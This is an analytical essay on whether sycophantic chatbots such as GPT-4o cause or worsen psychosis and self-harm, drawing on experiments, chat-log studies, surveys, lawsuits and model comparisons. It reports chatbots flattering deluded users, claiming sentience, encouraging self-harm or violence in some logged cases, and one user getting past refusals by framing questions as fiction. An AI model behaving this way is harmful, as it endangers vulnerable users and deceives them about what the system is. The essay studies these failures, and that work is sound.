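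A company can therefore make a chatbot more sycophantic without rewarding approval. Approval training may still contribute, because all five models had already been through the usual later stages of training, and the warm replies may have strengthened a tendency they learned there. Ibrahim and colleagues think the tendency could also come from human writing, where kind people often soften the truth.

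The rewriting instructions also partly created the link between warmth and agreement. They asked GPT-4o to validate users' feelings, and the models seem to have extended this to facts. The questions were short, and no model had to claim that it was conscious. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, but leave open whether this would work. For now, their results make Suleyman's explanation an addition to the sycophancy account, because a chatbot that acts like a caring friend is also more likely to agree.

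### Models that seem to know better

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares see the same cases as an example of a broader failure of alignment, in which developers train for one thing and get a "brittle" stand-in that stops matching what they wanted in unfamiliar situations. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that ChatGPT will readily agree that nobody should feed a person's psychosis and can explain how to avoid it, yet it calls people brilliant as they are becoming psychotic. OpenAI spent months trying to stop this while the press attacked it, and as of August 2025 had not succeeded.

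They compare the chatbot to a man called John, who agrees that flattery is bad for people close to psychosis but keeps telling his pre-psychotic friends that they are geniuses. Nobody should give John a lot of power, however fragile his friends were and however well he treats everyone else. The comparison works as a judgement of conduct, but it doesn't show how many of the friends would have become ill without him.

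The model also may not know better in the way John does. John presumably recognises his friends' condition when he talks to them. Gemini rejected Brooks's theory in a new conversation but endorsed it partway through the old one. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as another sign of the gap between knowledge and behaviour, but the model may have failed to recognise a delusion inside a long story. A better test would be to stop such a conversation, ask the same model whether the user seems delusional, and then let it continue. If it answered yes and went back to flattering the user, the comparison with John would hold.

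The claim that nobody trained for this behaviour is weaker, because OpenAI had rewarded thumbs-up clicks. Dohnány and colleagues call sycophancy a proxy failure, meaning that the developer rewards something measurable instead of what it wants. Sycophancy is still an alignment failure in the broad sense, since OpenAI's own rules forbade it, but it can be explained without supposing that the model has strange drives. The warmth experiment is better evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares, because the models became less accurate even though the replies they were trained on were supposed to keep the facts intact.

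Business incentives also explain part of the failure. Yudkowsky and Soares quote OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5, in which the company reported that the new model gave sycophantic replies to fewer than 6% of prompts designed to elicit them, down from 14.5%. OpenAI added that such reductions can sometimes lower user satisfaction. If reducing sycophancy makes users less satisfied, a company may stop before it solves the problem, even if it knows how to go further. But OpenAI more than halved the rate by changing its training while under similar commercial pressure, so incentives do not fully determine how a model behaves either.

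Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies to get AI-induced psychosis mostly under control eventually, but say this would only hide the underlying problem. Their theory is hard to test on these cases because it would fit whether companies succeed or fail. Their prediction that other strange behaviour will keep appearing is easier to check. Their argument is compatible with the sycophancy account, since they treat sycophancy as the behaviour that harms users and suggest why companies struggle to remove it.

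### Coincidence and confusion

John David Pressman, who writes about the psychology of language models, pointed out in July 2025 that with enough users, some will become psychotic whatever the chatbot does. He thought the coverage had "all the hallmarks of a moral panic" because journalists like such stories so much and so many groups, from AI protesters to therapists, have reasons to spread them.

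Rough arithmetic supports him. He put ChatGPT's daily users at 122 million. About 27 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, about 32,000 of those users would develop one each year even if chatbots had no effect. Many would have been talking to ChatGPT at the time, and some would have had delusions about it. A few dozen press reports therefore can't show that chatbots cause psychosis.

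Pressman thought the problem was real. He considered GPT-4o far too sycophantic, blamed RLHF for this, and thought ChatGPT's memory and users' isolation made things worse. He added that users are confused about what the machine is. A chatbot that cannot search the web may write something that looks like search results, and a user may think the search feature is real. Brooks made a similar mistake when he believed that ChatGPT had reported his case to OpenAI.

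Pressman wanted companies to warn users that models can simulate emotions and mystical revelations, which conflicts with Suleyman's advice that models should avoid such displays. Pressman knew of at least three people whose trouble began partly because they had assumed that a language model was a mindless text predictor. They were shocked when it seemed to express emotions, and its replies reinforced their surprise. A company could both warn users and limit the displays. Telling users only that the chatbot is a machine might leave some of them less prepared for what it writes, but three cases are too few to tell.

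### Causing, triggering and worsening

Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025), in *The Psychogenic Machine*, write that heavy chatbot use appears to "trigger, exacerbate, or contribute to" psychotic symptoms. Triggering or exacerbating an illness is different from causing one. A chatbot causes an illness if the person would never have become ill without it. It triggers an episode if it sets off an illness the person was already prone to, which something else might have set off later. It exacerbates an illness if it worsens one that has already begun, for example by strengthening a delusion or encouraging the person to stop taking medication.

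The best attempt to count such cases is *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, a post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He asked readers to take a survey without telling them the subject, and 4,156 replied. They reported 77 cases of AI psychosis among people close to them. Alexander assumed that each reader had about 150 such people, which gives roughly one case in 8,000, and he rounded this to a yearly rate of 1 in 10,000. As a check, he used the same method to estimate how many people have an identical twin or are called Michael, and came close to the true figures. The survey may still have missed cases, because people are less likely to know what a friend discusses with ChatGPT than to know the friend's name.

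Readers described 60 cases clearly enough for him to classify them as apparent AI psychosis. They can be matched loosely to the three claims:

| Claim | Without the chatbot, the person would have | Cases in the survey that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Caused | Stayed well | 6 people with apparent psychosis and no reported risk factors |
| Triggered | Stayed well for longer, perhaps for good | 19 people with risk factors such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories |
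| Worsened | Been ill anyway, but less severely | 19 people who already had a psychotic illness |

The other 16 had developed odd beliefs without becoming clearly ill. Counting only the six, Alexander estimated a strict rate of 1 in 100,000 people a year. That would be a small addition to the ordinary rate of new psychotic illness and could easily go unnoticed in health statistics. It would still mean about 7,000 cases a year in a group the size of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users.

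All of this depends on what friends happened to know and mention. Brooks, for example, would be hard to classify, because he used cannabis and the clinicians disagreed about whether he was psychotic. *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, a 2026 critique of the concept, warns that nobody knows the diagnosis in most published cases.

All three claims can also be true of the same person. Alexander compares delusions to sleeplessness in bipolar disorder, which is both a symptom and a cause of mania. A chatbot might make someone slightly more convinced of a strange idea, and the excitement might keep them awake until the lack of sleep sets off a full manic episode. This could happen only in someone who was already prone to the illness.

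Dohnány and colleagues describe a delusional spiral as a feedback loop that depends on the user as well as the chatbot. Each suspicion that the chatbot validates stays in the conversation and shapes its later replies. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, and many are isolated, so they are likely to be at greater risk. The researchers see sycophancy as one of the behaviours that drive the loop, along with role-play and the imitation of human traits. Two of them had seen similar patterns in patients at British clinics. Their lead clinical author, Matthew Nour, also works at Microsoft AI.

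To test the idea, they had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a user who felt left out of a team lunch, and another play the chatbot. In 300 conversations of ten turns each, paranoia in one speaker's message predicted paranoia in the other's next message. The effect was somewhat stronger from user to chatbot (a coefficient of 0.45) than from chatbot to user (0.37). But the researchers had told the simulated users how paranoid to be, and had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. The result shows that GPT-4o-mini can play out such a loop with itself, but not how often a real person would enter one.

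They liken the loop to *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which a psychotic person passes a delusion to someone close to them. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* objects that a chatbot isn't psychotic, so it can't take the first person's role. The comparison still suggests a useful test. Alexander notes that separating the two people usually cures the second one. If a chatbot is keeping a delusion going, the delusion should fade when the user stops talking to it, whereas an independent illness should continue. Brooks lost his belief soon after Gemini contradicted it, which fits the first possibility, but his is only one case.

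A user's vulnerability does not rule out sycophancy as a cause of harm. The therapy model that Williams and colleagues trained, for example, was harmful only to susceptible users. Vulnerability would explain the harm on its own only if the same people would have become just as ill using a chatbot that disagreed with them. Neither Alexander's survey nor the paranoia simulation makes that comparison.

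## What chat logs, experiments and newer models show

To make this comparison in an experiment, researchers would have to give vulnerable people a chatbot that might make them ill. They have instead studied the chat logs of people who came to harm, tested sycophantic advice on volunteers, and replayed old conversations to newer models.

### The logs of 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) analyses 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many of these people belonged to a support group for such users, and most of the messages came from conversations with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 behaviours and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to check every message for them.

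The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages, according to Moore and colleagues' summary of the published version (80% in the introduction to an earlier version). The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs. More than 45% of all messages showed signs of delusion, but this broad category includes talk of AI "awakening".

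Like Adler's figures for Brooks, these have no comparison group. The 19 people also volunteered because they felt harmed, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. The sycophancy category includes reflective summaries, in which the chatbot restates what the user has said. These appeared in 36.3% of chatbot messages, but good therapists use them too. The 37.5% of chatbot messages that attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas are better evidence of sycophancy.

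Gemini's labels are also imperfect, matching the human majority's on 77.9% of 560 test messages, with a kappa of 0.566 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The human raters agreed with one another only slightly more, at 0.613. In the randomly drawn half of the test, Gemini flagged 49 messages for the behaviour in question, while the human majority flagged 25. The published rates may be too high, though the error varies by behaviour.

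Moore and colleagues also used a regression to predict how many messages remained in a conversation, controlling for how far along it was. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. After the chatbot claimed sentience, it was more than 50% longer. Such messages might keep people talking, but people already attached to a chatbot probably talk longer and express romantic interest more often.

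### Who influences whom

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the order of messages in these logs to test whether the chatbots merely echoed their users. Their model predicts whether a user's next message will endorse a delusion:

$$\text{log-odds} = \alpha + \beta_{\text{bot}}\, z_{\text{bot}} + \beta_{\text{user}}\, z_{\text{user}}$$

Here $z_{\text{bot}}$ rises each time the chatbot endorses a delusion and then decays, and $z_{\text{user}}$ tracks the user's endorsements in the same way. Each $\beta$ measures the strength of the corresponding influence. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's next message. The last column below converts the average effects from log-odds into odds.

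| Influence | Immediate strength ($\beta$) | Half-life in turns | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

The model fitted the data significantly worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on the user. So the chatbot's delusional statements help to predict the user's later ones, even after accounting for the user's own earlier statements. This is evidence against the view that chatbots only repeat what deluded people tell them.

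This does not prove that either speaker influences the other, because something else could affect both. If a conversation turns to telepathy, both may produce delusional messages for a while without either persuading the other. The labelling may add to the problem, since the model that labelled each message was also given the three before it.

The largest average effect was the chatbot's influence on itself. Mehta and colleagues contrast this with sycophancy, and it fits Toner's picture of the chatbot as an improviser keeping a story going. Training a model to disagree with a user's latest claim may therefore not stop it from continuing a story it has already helped to build.

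### Experiments on ordinary quarrels

The best evidence that sycophancy can change beliefs comes from people who were not deluded. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with Reddit. In the third, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight turns.

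| Experiment | Feeling in the right (1–7 scale) | Willingness to make amends (1–7 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying the style of the reply | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined quarrel, varying the supposed source | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The figures compare the sycophantic group with the other group. In the imagined quarrels, the other group read criticism, so part of the gap may come from the criticism persuading some of them. The effects were smallest in the live chat, which is closest to normal use.

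A warm, humanlike style made no significant difference to either outcome, and neither did telling people that a human had written the reply. This counts somewhat against Suleyman's explanation, at least for brief advice. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies better and were more willing to use the sycophantic model again, so a company that optimises for either approval or return visits has a reason to keep the sycophancy.

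The experiments show that agreement can make people surer of themselves, but not that weeks of it can make someone lose touch with reality. The participants had one short exchange, and nobody measured delusions. Cheng and colleagues also deliberately chose fairly minor conflicts, and people can reasonably disagree about who was right in a quarrel.

### Does the argument extend to self-harm?

The 19 users' logs contain 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm, all checked by hand by two researchers. According to Moore and colleagues, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4% of cases. In 9.9%, or about seven cases, it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. When users expressed violent thoughts about others, the chatbot encouraged them in 33.3% of cases and discouraged them in 16.7%.

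Seven cases are too few for a reliable rate, and the category combines different failures. Telling someone that their wish to die makes sense is agreeing with them, while supplying information about methods is a safeguard failure that even a cold, blunt chatbot could have.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to their complaint and Kashmir Hill's reporting in the New York Times, ChatGPT validated his despair and repeatedly gave him crisis-line details, but it also answered questions about methods. He got around some refusals by saying that he was writing a story. OpenAI's automated systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, but the conversations continued.

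In one exchange, he wrote that he wanted to leave something where his family would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT urged him not to, arguing against the part of him that wanted help rather than agreeing with it. Sycophancy may have contributed to his trust in ChatGPT, but it doesn't explain that reply or the information about methods.

OpenAI denies that it caused his death. It says that he had been suicidal long before, and that ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times. In August 2025 it also acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.4. Adding 350 earlier messages to the conversation raised the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%.

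Many of the lawsuits do blame sycophantic design. Seven suits filed against OpenAI in November 2025, including Brooks's, allege that the company released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Others followed in 2026:

- A mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's suicide, as reported in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*.
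- A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking before a suicide attempt (Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*).
- In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

An early ruling may not settle whether these allegations are true. In a Florida suit over a mass shooting, for example, OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A judge ruling on such a request normally assumes that the alleged facts are true and considers whether they would make the company liable. Courts usually leave causation for a later stage.

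There is also some evidence that chatbots prevent suicides. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 student users of the companion chatbot Replika in late 2021. About 3% said that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. The survey relied on self-reports, had no control group and predates ChatGPT. It is weak evidence that companion chatbots save lives, just as the lawsuits are weak evidence that they cause deaths, but anyone estimating the overall effect would have to consider both.

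### How common is it?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million.

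These figures include everyone who showed such signs, whatever the cause, though people often cite them as the number of users harmed. Pressman's point about coincidence applies here too, since about one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia and about one American adult in 20 reports serious thoughts of suicide each year.

Signs of psychosis are also hard to measure because they are rare. Suppose that 5 users in 10,000 show them, and that a classifier finds all 5 but wrongly flags 2 more. It would report a rate of 0.07% instead of 0.05%, and more than a quarter of the users it flagged would be false alarms. A classifier could also miss people like Brooks, whose conversations were mostly about mathematics.

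The estimates still help show how many people could be harmed. If ChatGPT made even 1% of those 560,000 people worse, that would be 5,600 people in one week. OpenAI's figures do not show whether the true share is zero, 1% or much higher.

### Do less sycophantic models do less harm?

DelusionEval tests whether newer models behave better in the conversations that went wrong. Moore and colleagues took 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages each from the logs of 18 users. They gave each model the conversation up to one of the user's messages, had it write the next reply, and returned to the original transcript for the next test. GPT-5.1 judged the replies. The table shows how often some of the models displayed each behaviour, in excerpts chosen for that behaviour.

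| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Attributed grand significance | Claimed sentience | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 81.8% | 81.1% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, rerun | 36.7% | 45.1% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 6.7% | 13.9% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 22.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 33.3% | 50.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 49.1% | 66.2% | 37.4% |
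| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.5% | 10.9% | 5.7% |

OpenAI's improvement is large, but newer models were not always better. GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, endorsed delusions in only 18.5% of replies. Companies can evidently make this behaviour more or less common.

The fairest comparison is with the rerun of GPT-4o, because the researchers picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. The original conversations may also have involved ChatGPT's memory and system prompt, which the test leaves out. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers almost never test the chat apps people actually use. DelusionEval may therefore make models look safer than they are in practice.

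The clearest evidence that reducing sycophancy is not enough comes from Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model. It had the lowest overall sycophancy score of any model tested, yet it discouraged self-harm in only 5.7% of replies. Grok 4.20 endorsed delusions far more often than GPT-4o but also discouraged self-harm more often. Not every reply in these excerpts needed to discourage self-harm, but the differences between models still matter because they all answered the same messages.

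Long conversations caused problems that sycophancy scores did not capture. In GPT-5.4, each additional 100 messages of history raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about four percentage points and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about four, with no clear change in sycophancy. The first two effects remained after the researchers controlled for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way.

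DelusionEval cannot show whether users would have fared better with another model, because the users' messages were already written. If a chatbot had disagreed with a user on the first day, that person might have dropped the idea, argued, or switched to a more agreeable chatbot.

OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o comes closer to a test on real users. The company replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it for paying users within days after an outcry, and removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The protests showed how attached some people were to the model. Withdrawal may have carried risks, since users in the 19 logs often feared that OpenAI would erase "their" chatbot, and this fear seemed to contribute to delusions about the company. About a tenth of the messages in the logs came from conversations with GPT-5. Moore and colleagues found sycophancy and delusional content there too,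 though they had too little data to compare it with GPT-4o.

If fewer users showed signs of psychosis after OpenAI removed GPT-4o, that would support the sycophancy account, but other safeguards changed over the same period. OpenAI could get a clearer answer from its A/B tests, which already assign users to different models at random. If the models in a test differed mainly in sycophancy, the company could follow both groups for several months and count how many people in each began showing signs of delusion or suicidal intent.
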